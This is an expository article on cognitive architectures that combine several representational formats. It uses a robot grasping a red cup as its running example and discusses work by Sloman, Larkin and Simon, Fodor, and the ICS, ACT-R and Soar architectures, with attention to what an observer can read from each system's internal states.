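# Cognitive architectures with several representational formats, and how their internal states can be understood

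## Representations, formats and subsystems

A cognitive architecture is a specification of the lasting parts of a mind or an artificial agent, such as its memories, planner and motor control, and of how those parts work together. In many architectures, and probably in the human brain, the parts encode information in different ways. A planner may use sentence-like structures, the navigation system a map, the arm controller a set of joint angles, and a component that checks the others a single number. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, held that a mind's parts share no common code. These differences make it hard to find out what such an agent currently represents, because a method that works on one part will usually fail on another. A program that parses logical sentences cannot interpret a joint angle, and a person who can read the map still cannot tell what the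 arm is about to do.

### The basic terms

"Representation" has a loose sense and a strict one. In the loose sense, common in machine learning, any internal state that carries information about something represents it. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* how broad this is, since a person's heart rate would then represent their excitement. They distinguish carrying information from three further properties: the information may be useful for the system's goals, it may be in a format that other parts of the system could use, and those parts may actually use it. In the strict sense, a *representation* is an internal state that stands for something and that the system uses because it stands for that thing.

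How a system uses a representation matters because without that use the representation could not be wrong. Baker and colleagues describe a person wearing prism glasses that flip the visual image, who reaches left for an object on the right. The person's visual states carry just as much information about the scene as anyone else's, and are wrong only in relation to what the person does with them.

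The *content* of a representation is what it stands for, which may be an object, a property, a place, or a whole state of affairs such as a cup being on a shelf. Philosophers distinguish the content from the *vehicle*, the internal state that carries it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that research on neural networks often blurs the two. The word "feature" sometimes means a pattern of activity inside the network and sometimes the thing the pattern stands for, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge.

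A representation's *format* is the way it encodes its content, and this determines which operations are easy to perform. Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2014), in *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action*, illustrate the distinction between format and content with directions to a station. Two lines on a map that show different routes differ in content, whereas a line on the map and a list of written instructions for the same route differ in format. The map makes it easy to reverse the route or count how often it crosses the river, but the instructions may make it easier to list the landmarks.

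Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani (2023), in *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*, define a format more exactly, as the values that each part of a representation can take, together with the limits that one part's value puts on the others. They compare this to toy action figures. Some have arms that stop at any angle, some have arms that stop only at a few fixed points, and in some, moving one leg also moves the other. The definition deliberately doesn't mention sentences or maps. In *Frames of Discovery and the Format of Cognitive Representation*, Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani warn that internal states may have formats with no counterpart on paper, so "sentence-like" and "map-like" are best taken as first guesses.

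A *subsystem* is a part of an agent with its own job, its own internal states and limited connections to the other parts. An *interface* is the point where one subsystem passes information to another, along with the form that information takes. Because connections are limited, a state can be orderly and still have no effect on other subsystems. For example, a brain area cannot use activity in another area that has no way of influencing it. Whether a subsystem can use a signal also depends on its decoder. As Baker and colleagues explain, signals leaving the retina carry the identity of the object in view, but a simple decoder cannot extract it, much as an encrypted file represents its original contents only for somebody with the key.

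A *latent vector* is a list of numbers inside a neural network that encodes information in a way the network learned in training. Early work on image networks suggested that single units might stand for single properties, such as red or a vertical edge. According to Williams and colleagues, many researchers now think that networks spread each property over many units. On this view, a property corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activity patterns, and a network can represent a great many properties by using directions that are almost at right angles to one another.

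### One red cup, five encodings

Suppose a robot must put a red cup on a shelf. The cup is 0.6 m ahead and 0.2 m to the left, measured from the shoulder of the robot's arm. The planner holds a logical sentence, in which *c* is an arbitrary name for the cup and ∧ means "and":

Cup(c) ∧ Red(c) ∧ At(c, 0.6, 0.2) ∧ Goal(On(c, shelf))

The navigation system holds a grid map. Each square is 0.1 m on a side, 1 marks an occupied square, 0 an empty one, and S the shoulder:

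```
0 1 0 0 0    0.6 m ahead
0 0 0 0 0    0.5
0 0 0 0 0    0.4
0 0 0 0 0    0.3
0 0 0 0 0    0.2
0 0 0 0 0    0.1
0 0 0 S 0    0
```

The arm controller holds two angles, θ₁ for the shoulder and θ₂ for the elbow, that would bring the hand to the cup. The vision network holds a latent vector of, say, 512 numbers, beginning 0.31, −1.20, 0.07. A monitor that predicts whether the grasp will succeed holds the score 0.83.

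| Internal state | Read off at once | Takes computation |
|---|---|---|
| Logical sentence | The object is a cup, it is red, and it has to end up on the shelf | Its distance from the shoulder, √(0.6² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.63 m |
| Grid map | Which squares are occupied and which squares adjoin them | A path for the hand; the distance in metres |
| Joint angles | The posture to which the motors must bring the arm | Where the hand will then be, given the lengths of the upper arm and forearm |
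| Latent vector | For a person, nothing; for the network's next layer, whatever that layer uses | Colour, position or kind of object, with a decoder that somebody has trained for the purpose |
| Score of 0.83 | Whether the grasp clears a threshold, say 0.7 | How likely failure is, if the score is a true probability |

The vision researcher David Marr considered this unevenness a general fact about representations. In the passage reproduced in *Definition of Representation by Marr*, he says that making some information explicit pushes other information into the background, where it may be hard to recover. Information in the background is still there, so the distance can be calculated from the sentence, but the cup's colour can't be recovered from the grid at all. The score has lost nearly everything, since a blue cup, or a heavier one a little closer, might also have produced 0.83.

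Bobrow's *Dimensions of Representation* (1975) gives a similar example, in which a black square standing on its corner is represented as a matrix of ones and zeros, as a labelled unit linked to a point on a grid, and as a network connecting the square to its sides and their endpoints. The labelled unit has an explicit entry for the square's size, which is only implicit in the matrix. But the labelled unit links each object to the grid at only one point, so a program can move two objects to neighbouring points even if the real objects would overlap there. A robot's map that stored only the centre of each cup would have the same problem.

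The robot can treat the empty squares between shoulder and cup as free space only if the map is what Bobrow calls exhaustive, meaning that every object present is marked on it. The planner's sentence need not mention every object, so there may be others on the table.

### Vocabulary, coordinate frame and precision

Two subsystems may differ in format, as the sentence and the grid do. They may also differ in three other ways that are easy to mistake for a difference in format.

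*Vocabulary* is the set of things that a system of representations can name. If two planners both use logical sentences but only one has a symbol for red, the other cannot specify the red cup by its colour. Paraphrase can fill some gaps. Bobrow discusses a system by Roger Schank that expressed every action through eleven primitive units. In Bobrow's caricature, the statement that John killed someone becomes a thought of John's that caused an action that caused a man to be in the worst possible state of health. The drawback is that a program then needs a more complicated match to recognise a killing.

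The *coordinate frame* is the point and the set of directions from which a subsystem measures positions. For example, a cup may be 0.6 m ahead of a robot's shoulder and 0.2 m to the left. If the robot's camera faces the same way but sits 0.1 m behind the shoulder and 0.3 m to its left, the cup is 0.7 m ahead of the camera and 0.1 m to the right. Both pairs of numbers are correct and equally precise. But if the arm controller treated the camera's pair as measured from the shoulder, the hand would miss the cup by about 0.32 m, the distance between the camera and the shoulder.

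*Precision* is how finely a representation distinguishes one case from another. On a grid map with 0.1 m squares, cups 0.57 m and 0.63 m ahead get the same mark. Squares of 0.01 m would separate them, and it would still be a grid map. Sentences also vary in precision, from "near the shoulder" to a figure in millimetres.

Someone who knows the camera's position can convert exactly between the two frames in either direction, but no conversion restores the centimetre-scale detail that a coarse grid has lost. In practice, these differences also depend partly on format. Butterfill and Sinigaglia observe that no map can represent what the sentence "There could not be a mountain whose summit is inaccessible" represents, so the choice of format limits the vocabulary. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani treat a large enough difference in density, roughly how many distinct states lie between any two, as a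 difference in format. Their example is memory, where the brain may compress a detailed perception into a sparse gist and fill in the missing detail at recall.

### Analogical and Fregean representation

The philosopher Aaron Sloman gave an early answer, still cited, to the question of what separates a map from a sentence. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes wanted a program that would decide what to do by inference in a formal language. In *Interactions between Philosophy and Artificial Intelligence*, Sloman (1971) replied that a robot could also make valid inferences with maps, diagrams and models, and he set out to define what these have in common.

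In an *analogical* representation, the properties of the parts and the relations between them stand for properties and relations of parts of the thing represented. The 1 in the robot's grid lies two columns to the left of the S, and that relation stands for a relation in the room, so the grid needs no symbol for "left of". *Fregean* representations, which Sloman named after the logician Gottlob Frege, are formed by applying function-signs to argument-signs. "The brother of the wife of Tom" applies "the wife of" to "Tom", and then "the brother of" to the result. The structure of the phrase matches the steps for finding the man, not the structure of the man. Sloman's 1975 paper *Afterthoughts on Analogical Representations* added a clearer example. The phrase "the city 53 miles north of Brighton" contains "Brighton", but London, the city it denotes, does not contain Brighton.

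Sentences and pictures differ in how changing one part affects the rest. If "My uncle is in the garden" becomes "My elephant is in the garden", the other words stay the same. Replacing the uncle with an elephant in a picture will often require other changes too, because the elephant's outline hides different parts of the garden.

The 1975 paper also addresses readers' misunderstandings of the distinction. An analogical representation can be discrete rather than continuous, like a list of names in order of height. Its structure need not correspond one to one with the structure of what it represents. In a perspective drawing, for example, a mark higher on the page may stand for something higher up or something further away, depending on the context. An analogical representation can also be incomplete, like a map that shows only some of the towns. English mixes the two kinds of representation.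 "She shot him and kissed him" differs in meaning from "She kissed him and shot him" because the order of the words stands for the order of the events.

Sloman insisted that the two classes do not cover every representation, and the robot's representations support this claim. Its sentence is Fregean and its grid is analogical. The joint angles match the arm's posture joint by joint, but no part of them corresponds to a part of the cup or the room. The score fits neither class because both definitions require parts and it has none. Nobody could classify the latent vector by looking at its numbers.

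Sloman granted in 1975 that Fregean representations, suitably organised, can supply all the benefits of analogical ones. For example, a program can store a picture as a long set of assertions, each giving the value at one pair of coordinates. With a good index, it can move between neighbouring coordinates just as it would between neighbouring squares of the picture. Finding assertions in a robot's memory is therefore not enough to show that the robot reasons in sentences. That depends on which procedures operate on the assertions and whether they use the map-like order.

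### From format to content

The clause At(c, 0.6, 0.2) and the mark in the grid stand for the same fact, that something is at a certain place. They can share this content because content depends on what a state stands for and how the robot uses it, and different arrangements of parts can serve the same use. The match is not exact, because the mark covers a whole square rather than a point. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani similarly doubt that a photograph of a face has exactly the same content as a verbal description of it. But a close match is enough for many purposes, such as directing the hand to roughly the right place.

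The inference from format to content is much weaker. Without its caption, the grid above could just as well show a ship in a strait. LearnLab's *External representations*, which summarises an analysis by the psychologist Stephen Palmer, lists the correspondence between a representation and its subject as a separate component. A reader may see the colours on a weather map clearly but be unable to use it without knowing which temperature each colour represents.

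Place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is at a particular spot, are a less contrived example. Their map-like structure lies in which cells tend to fire together, not in the cells' physical layout, which doesn't follow the order of the places. There is evidence that the same system also serves tasks about "distances" between abstract concepts. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani conclude that place cells "may not always, nor even often, be about places".

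Knowing what activates a state is also not enough to determine its content. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem to neural networks. Suppose one direction in the robot's latent vector is active for red cups and also, in poor light, for red bowls. The direction might represent cups, in which case its activity for bowls is an error, or it might represent cups-or-dimly-lit-bowls, in which case there is no error. The correlations fit both readings equally well. One influential family of answers appeals to the state's function, meaning what evolution, training or design shaped it to do and how later subsystems use it. If the arm controller uses this activity to form a grip that suits cups and fails on bowls, that is a reason to count the response to bowls as an error.

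Landau and Keren conclude that even if two networks treat the same pairs of inputs as similar, this resemblance in internal structure does not establish what either network represents. Appealing to function looks like the most promising way to explain what a network represents, but the theory is unfinished. Williams and colleagues leave open whether a vector's content depends on the inputs that produce it, the behaviour it leads to, the training examples, or its relations to other vectors.

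Knowing a representation's content and format does not settle how the system uses it. The robot's memory could hold On(c, shelf) as a record of where the cup is or as a goal still to achieve. Philosophers call this a difference in attitude, like the one between believing something and intending it. The word "Goal" marks the difference in the planner's sentence. Williams and colleagues note that researchers have barely begun to investigate whether and how advanced neural networks mark it.

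## Why a system would use more than one format

The main argument for using more than one format is that the same information can take little computation to use in one format and a lot in another. The drawback is that a robot that encodes one cup in five ways has to keep the five encodings in agreement, which its designer could avoid by storing everything as sentences.

### Equal information, unequal cost

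*Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) calls two representations *informationally equivalent* if each contains enough information to construct the other. They are also *computationally equivalent* if a system can draw the same conclusions quickly and easily from either one.

They divide problem solving into three processes. *Search* locates the items that a rule of inference might apply to, *recognition* matches those items to the rule's conditions, and *inference* applies the rule and records the result. They define a sentential representation as a single sequence of items, like the sentences of a text. In a diagrammatic representation, each item has a position on a plane, and a program that attends to a position gets all the information there at once.

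Larkin and Simon's first example is a physics problem in which ropes and three pulleys connect two weights. The first weight is 1 unit, the system is in balance, and the task is to find the second weight. The solution takes seven inferences. The rope holding the first weight has a tension of 1, so it also has a tension of 1 on the far side of its pulley, so the rope holding up that pulley has a tension of 2, and so on until the second weight comes out at 5. Larkin and Simon wrote the problem as a list of 25 statements and counted 138 checks that a program would make while searching it. The first inference took 25 checks, because its rule applies only if the weight hangs from no other rope, and the program has to search the whole list to confirm that.

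With the diagrammatic version, the program moved from each position to a neighbouring one and never had more than two neighbours to consider. It sometimes tried a rule that didn't apply, but those attempts failed at once. It made the same seven inferences as before, so the reduction in work came from having less to search.

This "diagram" was the same set of statements rather than a picture, except that a letter for a location replaced each object's name. The example therefore supports a claim about how a program organises and searches its information, regardless of how the notation looks. It also fits Sloman's concession that well-indexed assertions can serve the same purpose as a picture.

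In their second example, from geometry, the difficulty is recognition. Two lines cross a pair of parallel lines and each other, and the task is to prove that the two resulting triangles are congruent. The theorems concern angles and sides, which hardly appear in the wording of the problem. Larkin and Simon's program started with 15 items and had to add 78 more, in 41 steps, to make explicit the points, segments, angles and triangles that a person sees in a drawing. The proof itself then took five steps. Larkin and Simon assume that the human eye supplies those 78 items with almost no effort. A robot has to compute them, although one that already has a vision system for other purposes may get some of them with little extra computation.

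In an experiment with several versions of the pulley problem, people found it up to six times easier to solve with diagrams than with sentences. But a table, which also groups some of the information by position, was no better overall than the sentences, and the diagram's proportional advantage did not grow as the problems became more complex. Easier search is therefore probably only part of the explanation. The participants may also have used the diagrams to recognise a route to the solution and plan ahead.

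### A hundred landmarks and one missing cup

Storage costs can differ as much as search costs. Suppose a robot has to know the straight-line distance between any two of 100 landmarks on flat ground. It could store a list with one entry for each pair, which makes 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 entries. Or it could store a map that gives each landmark two coordinates, 200 numbers in all, and calculate a distance whenever it needs one:

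d = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²)

One more landmark would add 100 entries to the list and two numbers to the map. The list and the map are informationally equivalent, except that the list leaves out compass directions and would fit a mirror image of the map just as well. The list's advantage is that the robot can look up a distance without calculating it.

The map is compact because the geometry of flat ground already limits which distances are possible. A list could give the distances between three landmarks as 3, 4 and 10 km. These distances are impossible, so they couldn't be drawn on a map, but the robot would need a separate check to catch them in a list. The same geometry makes the distance between two points equal in both directions, so the map can't replace a list of walking times, which may be longer uphill than downhill.

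Recanati (2008), in *Hybrid Reasoning and the Future of Iconic Representations*, gives a simpler example of a conclusion that requires no separate inference. Ann sits to the left of Gaston, and Gaston sits to the left of Isabel. A program that reasons in sentences needs a further rule, that "left of" is transitive, before it can conclude that Ann is to the left of Isabel, whereas someone who records the seating by writing A G I in a row has already represented that conclusion.

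This strength becomes a weakness when information is incomplete. Every mark on an ordinary map has a specific location, so the map cannot show that the cup is in either the kitchen or the bedroom without placing it in one of them. The planner can store the fact in one sentence, In(c, kitchen) ∨ In(c, bedroom), where ∨ means "or". The navigation system could keep two maps, one for each possibility, but ten objects with two possible rooms each would require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 maps.

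A special symbol for an unknown helps up to a point. Recanati gives the example of Mastermind, a game in which one player tries to discover a hidden row of coloured pawns and can write B B – Y R when the third colour is unknown. Similarly, a map could have a question mark for the cup in both rooms. But suppose the robot knows that the cup and the plate are in the same room, but not which one. Separate question marks for the two objects allow four combinations, two of which wrongly put them in different rooms. Recanati reports that Keith Stenning and Jon Oberlander, who study reasoning with diagrams, think only added linguistic symbols can express arbitrary dependences of this kind.

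### Savings in working programs

Researchers have tested whether these differences matter in practice by building programs that combine formats. Polyscheme is a cognitive architecture that can apply several kinds of representation and inference to one problem. Cassimatis's *Polyscheme* starts from the principle that different aspects of a situation call for different schemes. *An architectural framework for complex cognition* (Kurup, Bignoli and colleagues, 2011) adds that designers usually choose an agent's representation in advance. That works for a fixed task, but a single choice is unlikely to suit an agent that faces many kinds of task.

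Polyscheme agents were tested on placing objects in a grid under spatial constraints, understanding language, and planning. Coordinating several representations reportedly made inference less complex, improved scaling to larger problems, and made the representations more compact. The effects were significant even on small problems. Traditional symbolic programs could also have solved all three tasks, so the reported benefit is greater efficiency, not the ability to solve them.

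For the spatial task, the comparison was with satisfiability solvers, programs that take yes-or-no variables and logical constraints, called clauses, and look for values that satisfy every clause. Space is awkward for them. For example, a cup and a plate might stand on a 10 by 10 grid, with the cup in a column to the left of the plate's. A simple encoding has one variable for each combination of object and square, and one clause to rule out each forbidden pair of squares. A single "left of" then takes 5,500 clauses, or 84,000 on a 20 by 20 grid. With a diagram, once the program has put the plate in column 7, the squares still open to the cup form one region, columns 1 to 6.

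*Quantitative Spatial Reasoning for General Intelligence* (Kurup and Cassimatis, 2010) describes a solver that reasons about regions in this way. A companion paper, *Integrating Constraint Satisfaction and Spatial Reasoning* (Kurup and Cassimatis, 2010), reports that adding a diagram to a standard search method made it significantly faster on spatial problems and able to handle larger ones. *A spatial search framework for executing perceptions and actions in diagrammatic reasoning* (Banerjee and Chandrasekaran, 2010) describes a program that searches a diagram for solutions to two-dimensional problems. In two army applications, the program was more efficient than a well-known algebraic method. One would expect diagrams to do best on spatial problems, so the language and planning tasks are better evidence that mixing formats is useful more generally.

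### Speed, interference and history

A planner and a motor controller also work at different speeds. Suppose the robot's arm controller corrects the motors 500 times a second, while the planner takes half a second to choose a step. The controller has to make 250 corrections in that time, so it cannot wait for the planner. It works best with a few numbers on which it can repeat the same short calculation every 2 milliseconds. The planner benefits from leaving out the individual corrections, since a four-second reach takes 2,000 of them but a plan can refer to the whole reach with one clause, such as Grasp(c). The difference in speed is a strong reason for separate processes but a weaker one for separate formats, because a planner could also search through joint angles at coarse intervals.

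A second difficulty is interference, where learning one thing disrupts another. According to Jilk, Lebiere and colleagues (2008), in *SAL*, a single neural network cannot both learn general regularities and quickly pick up arbitrary new facts. A one-number memory gives the flavour of the problem. Suppose a robot estimates the weight of cups with the rule

new estimate = old estimate + η × (observed weight − old estimate)

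where η, the learning rate, lies between 0 and 1. The estimate stands at 300 g when the robot lifts a cup full of sand that weighs 900 g. With η = 0.01 the estimate rises to 306 g, so the robot has learned almost nothing about this cup. With η = 0.9 it jumps to 840 g, but the next ordinary cup pulls it back to 354 g and the sand-filled cup is nearly forgotten.

A network with many units can do better than a single number, but its code still has to suit the task. Jilk and colleagues explain that learning new facts quickly needs sparse codes, in which different memories share few active units and so seldom overwrite one another. Learning regularities needs a slow learning rate and overlapping codes. The overlap lets the network apply what it learns about one cup to similar cups. They match the sparse codes to the hippocampus and the overlapping ones to the neocortex.

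ACT-R, a cognitive architecture that models human memory and problem solving, is a counterexample because it handles both fast and slow learning in one memory for facts. It stores each fact as a symbolic "chunk" that it can create at once, and gives the chunk a numerical activation level that grows slowly with use. The interference argument therefore applies to networks with certain learning rules, not to every possible memory. ACT-R arguably avoids interference by combining symbols and continuous quantities in a single store, which is a mixture of formats on a smaller scale.

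Formats may also differ for reasons that bring no benefit. Swapping two units in a hidden layer of a neural network, along with all their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged. A layer of 512 such units therefore has 512! (512 × 511 × … × 1) equivalent arrangements, and nothing makes two separately trained networks arrive at the same one. Such networks often learn codes that are similar apart from the arrangement of units, but a component that reads one network's vectors directly may still get nonsense from the other's.

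Reusing existing components can also give a system more than one format. ACT-R's designers based its perceptual and motor modules largely on an earlier architecture called EPIC. Jilk and colleagues went further and replaced ACT-R's visual module with a network from Leabra, an architecture that models the brain's neural circuits. Given the typed command "find armor", the combined agent moved through the rooms of a video game, recognised the armour and picked it up. However, its designers gave it the locations of objects and navigation points in symbolic form. ACT-R's own visual module could not recognise objects in raw images, and existing Leabra models could not organise a search lasting several minutes. In this case, keeping two formats took less work than rebuilding either component in the other's format.

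Evolution is more limited in what it can reuse. Every change to a brain has to keep the animal functioning, so new abilities generally build on circuits that already do something else. Kralik argues in *Architectural Design of Mind and Brain from an Evolutionary Perspective* that an accurate model of the whole mind has to take its evolution into account.

### The case for a common format

Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that thinking takes place in an internal language, whose symbols combine by rules much as words do. This language is not English or any other spoken language, and infants can reason about objects and other people's goals before they learn to talk. One argument for it is that people who can think one thought can also think related ones. For example, anyone who can think that the cup is on the plate can also think that the plate is on the cup. Recombinable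 symbols would explain this, since both thoughts use the same parts. The marks on a map can also be rearranged to represent different locations, but a map has no obvious way to show that Mary *believes* the cup is on the plate.

The main practical advantage of a single format is that a system can freely combine facts from different domains to draw inferences. Suppose a robot sees that a cup is cracked, remembers that cracked cups leak, and hears that nothing leaky may go on the shelf. If all three facts are sentences in one language, a general rule of inference is enough to conclude that the cup must stay off the shelf. If one is an image, one a vector and one a sentence, the system needs a procedure to combine them, and perhaps another for each new mixture of formats.

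A system with a single format also needs no translators. Translating directly between each pair of five formats, in both directions, takes 5 × 4 = 20 translators, and routing every message through a sixth format takes ten.

Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum revived Fodor's hypothesis in *The Best Game in Town* (2023). They describe six properties that tend to occur together in language-like representations: separable parts, roles that different things can fill, a structure of predicates and arguments, logical operators, availability for inference, and abstract content. Some of their evidence comes from studies of perception, in which people can forget an object's colour while remembering its orientation. This suggests that visual memory stores the two as separate parts. They also cite experiments on reasoning by exclusion, in which young children and some animals see that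 one of two hiding places is empty and choose the other. A sceptic can reply that the child keeps two possibilities in mind and rules one out, without representing "or".

Recanati uses evidence about "or" to argue for the opposite view. People reason better about facts joined by "and" than about alternatives, as one would expect if they mainly used diagrams. But limited memory might equally explain the difference, since keeping track of alternatives is more work in any format. Larkin and Simon mention a deeper objection from the psychologist John Anderson, that no operational test can distinguish an internal proposition from an internal diagram. Researchers observe how fast and accurately people respond, and a different procedure working on a different format might produce the same pattern.

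Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum argue that the mind uses a language of thought, but they do not claim it is the only format. Their view is compatible with maps and motor representations elsewhere in the mind. However, it counts against a division in which perception uses only images and planning uses only sentences.

### The pluralist reply

Pluralists can answer that using a single format often shifts work elsewhere instead of removing it. The 138 checks in the pulley problem and the 5,500 clauses for "left of" result from avoiding a second format. Some translation is also unavoidable, because cameras supply pixels and motors take currents. Recent robot models that treat words and actions as one stream of tokens use fewer formats for input and output, but still have to turn the action tokens into movement.

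Reasoning across domains doesn't require one language for everything either. Recanati argues that the parts of a hybrid system may need no connection except reference to the same objects. If the planner's symbol *c* and a mark on the map both stand for the same cup, the planner can request the cup's distance and receive a number without translating the map into sentences. But the planner can get only the kinds of answer that designers built the interface to give. If they didn't include a way to ask whether the cup's path is clear, the planner can't use that information even though it is in the map.

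*A Cognitive Architecture Based on Dual Process* observes that the difficulty of designing interfaces between subsystems limits many hybrid systems, even when the subsystems share their basic concepts. *An Architecture for Adaptive Algorithmic Hybrids* identifies incompatible data structures and algorithms as the main obstacle for such systems. It proposes that every method should support the same five functions but keep its own data structures.

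Each extra format also needs its own rules for recognising things. Larkin and Simon point out that someone fluent in both Russian and English will struggle to read Russian in Roman letters, despite knowing the language and the alphabet. They suggest that physics students who refuse to draw diagrams may have a similar problem, since a diagram is of little use to someone who hasn't learned the inferences that go with it. Similarly, a new map format would not help a robot that had no procedures for reading it.

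### Any agent, or only an evolved one

The demands of search and recognition affect every agent with limited time and memory, and the difference in speed between planning and control affects every agent with a body. Built and evolved networks both suffer interference when they learn many things through shared connections, but an engineer can add a different kind of memory, which a brain cannot do. Engineers can also train all the parts of a system together, or rebuild an old component if its format causes too many problems. Only evolved brains have to build on inherited circuits without being able to start again. Some of their formats may therefore be relics that no designer would choose, so finding a format in people is only weak evidence that a robot needs it.

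## How hand-built cognitive architectures divide and connect their formats

The designer of an agent with several formats has to decide what each subsystem sends to the others and which one translates between formats. For example, if a person says "the red cup" while a red cup is in view, the agent has to connect the phrase it hears with the cup it sees. Architectures differ in where they make this connection and in how much an observer could read at that point.

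### Interacting Cognitive Subsystems

The psychologist Philip Barnard began Interacting Cognitive Subsystems (ICS) in the 1970s as a theory of human short-term memory, which psychologists usually drew as a box of its own. Barnard recounts in *The Interacting Cognitive Subsystems (ICS) project* that he suspected it was only a by-product of the processes for understanding and producing speech. The version he published in 1985 had eight subsystems, and later work on emotion with the psychologist John Teasdale added a ninth, for the state of the body. Each has its own code:

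| Subsystem | What its code describes | Main conversions |
|---|---|---|
| Acoustic | Pitch, loudness and timbre | To word form and implicational |
| Visual | Colours, brightness and edges | To object and implicational |
| Body-state | Touch, posture, taste and smell | To implicational |
| Word form ("morphonolexical") | Speech sounds and words in order | To propositional and articulatory |
| Object | Things and their arrangement in space | To propositional, limb and, in reading, word form |
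| Propositional | Specific facts about specific things | To word form, object and implicational |
| Implicational | The general, felt sense of a situation | To propositional and to bodily reactions |
| Articulatory | Planned speech movements | To speech |
| Limb | Other planned movements | To the muscles |

All nine subsystems have the same internal layout. Information arrives in the subsystem's own code, and one process copies it into an *image record*, a memory of what that subsystem has received. Other processes convert the information into the codes of other subsystems before sending it to them.

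The phrase "the red cup" reaches the acoustic subsystem as a changing pattern of pitch and loudness. One process converts this pattern into word form, and a second converts the words into a proposition about a particular object. Meanwhile, the visual subsystem converts light from the cup into object code, which another process also converts into a proposition. The architecture can therefore combine information from speech and sight in the propositional code.

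Each conversion can leave out information. For example, tone of voice doesn't change which English words a speaker has used, so the word form need not include it. Pitch does distinguish words in Cantonese, so Barnard treats the conversions as learned. An English speaker's tone still affects the listener, because a separate process converts the acoustic code directly into implicational code. A listener may therefore feel uneasy about a request even though the proposition is only that somebody wants a cup.

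ICS has no central executive, the component that directs everything else in many theories. Barnard objected that such theories assign most of the mind's work to one poorly specified component. In ICS, limits on the processes themselves provide part of the control. For example, a process can handle only one stream of information at a time, so if two people speak at once, the conversion to word form can follow only one of them. A process can also work from the image record instead of the live input, and Barnard associates this way of working with focal awareness. The record can help to complete a phrase interrupted by a slammed door.

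The rest of the control comes from exchanges between the two meaning subsystems. A sense that something is wrong may produce the proposition "I have annoyed her", which then strengthens that sense. Barnard and Teasdale used this kind of loop to explain how depressed people get stuck in negative thoughts about themselves.

Barnard and Bowman (2003), in *Rendering information processing models of cognition and affect computationally explicit*, turned part of the theory into a program that models the attentional blink, in which people watching a rapid stream of items often miss a second target that appears shortly after the first. Attention in the program depends on exchanges between the two kinds of meaning, so the program shows that control is possible without an executive. The program is weaker evidence for ICS as a whole, because Barnard says the models in this line of work were not entirely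 faithful to the subsystems' internal layout.

The original evidence has a similar weakness. Barnard listed the findings about short-term memory and then looked for an architecture that would fit them all, so its agreement with those findings is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. He also accepts that ICS yields no predictions without further assumptions about the task, the person's abilities and how control passes between processes.

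If ICS is right, an observer can read very little of a person's internal state directly. An implicational state has to pass through propositional, word-form and articulatory codes before it becomes speech, and Barnard concludes that implicational meanings are fundamentally ineffable. Someone who could tap the connections between subsystems would see more, but would need to know nine codes. They still wouldn't see the image records and learned conversions inside the subsystems.

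### ACT-R's buffers

In ACT-R, the modules do the translating. Each module communicates with the rest of the system through one or more buffers, and a buffer holds a single chunk, a set of labelled slots with values. Peebles and Cheng, in *Multiple Representations in Cognitive Architectures*, explain that the vision module represents an object by two chunks, one for its features and one for its location. In simplified form, the cup might give:

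```
object-7              location-7
  kind     cup          x    212
  colour   red          y    148
```

In ACT-R, the words "red" and "cup" also arrive as chunks, and if-then rules connect them to the object by comparing slots. The architecture selects one rule at a time, about every 50 milliseconds, and the chosen rule might send the motor module a request to reach for location-7.

An observer can easily read the slots and a status field that shows whether the module is busy or has failed. The slots don't show how the module arrived at "red". In many ACT-R models this takes little processing, because the simulated screen supplies the colour as a symbol.

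The numbers that govern memory lie behind what Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, calls a "wall". The agent's rules can't test or change them directly. The main one is the activation of each chunk in long-term memory, for which ACT-R's standard formula, leaving out noise and context, is

A = ln(t₁^−0.5 + t₂^−0.5 + …)

where each t is the time in seconds since one use of the chunk. If the agent used a fact about the cup once, 4 seconds ago, A = ln(0.5) ≈ −0.69. If it used the fact twice, 9 and 36 seconds ago, the sum is 1/3 + 1/6, so A is again −0.69. Laird notes that an agent can learn about activation indirectly by timing its retrievals. But retrieval time depends on A, so the two histories would give the same time. A researcher with access to the running program can read the activation itself, though that number alone doesn't separate the histories either.

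ACT-R has a second kind of retrieval that blends all the matching memories into a weighted average, so an observer can misinterpret even a readable chunk. If the agent remembers a 300 g cup and a 900 g cup, and the memories have weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the buffer will contain a mass of 450 g. An observer might mistake this for the memory of a particular cup, although the agent has never lifted one with that mass.

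### Soar's symbols and scenes

Soar, a general architecture for AI agents that dates from the early 1980s, has a symbolic working memory and a separate spatial-visual system. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) gives an example in which a person asks the agent to imagine the word "WOW" and turn it upside down. Rules parse the request and send a symbol for the word to the spatial-visual system, which retrieves an image and rotates it. The spatial-visual system then recognises the result as "MOM" and puts that word into working memory, where rules can look up its meaning. Only commands and words pass between the two, and the image never enters working memory.

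For robots, the spatial-visual system holds a *scene graph*, a tree of objects with shapes, positions and rotations. Symbols identify the objects. *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* describes a Soar agent whose working memory includes explicit links between words, internal symbols and objects in the scene. An observer could use these links to look up which object the agent takes "the red cup" to mean.

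Most spatial facts enter working memory only when the agent requests them. The manual page on Soar's *Spatial Visual System* gives the example of testing whether a car intersects a pole. The agent names the test and the two objects, and gets back a record with both names and the value "false". The record is the same whether the car misses the pole by a millimetre or a kilometre. An agent that needs the distance has to request it as well.

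The answer also depends on whether Soar compares the objects' shapes or the upright boxes that enclose them. Suppose a thin rod lies diagonally from (0, 0) to (1, 1), in metres, and a small cup stands at (0.8, 0.2). The cup is inside the rod's box, so the box test returns "true", although the rod passes about 0.42 m from the cup's centre. To interpret the record, an observer has to check the command that produced it.

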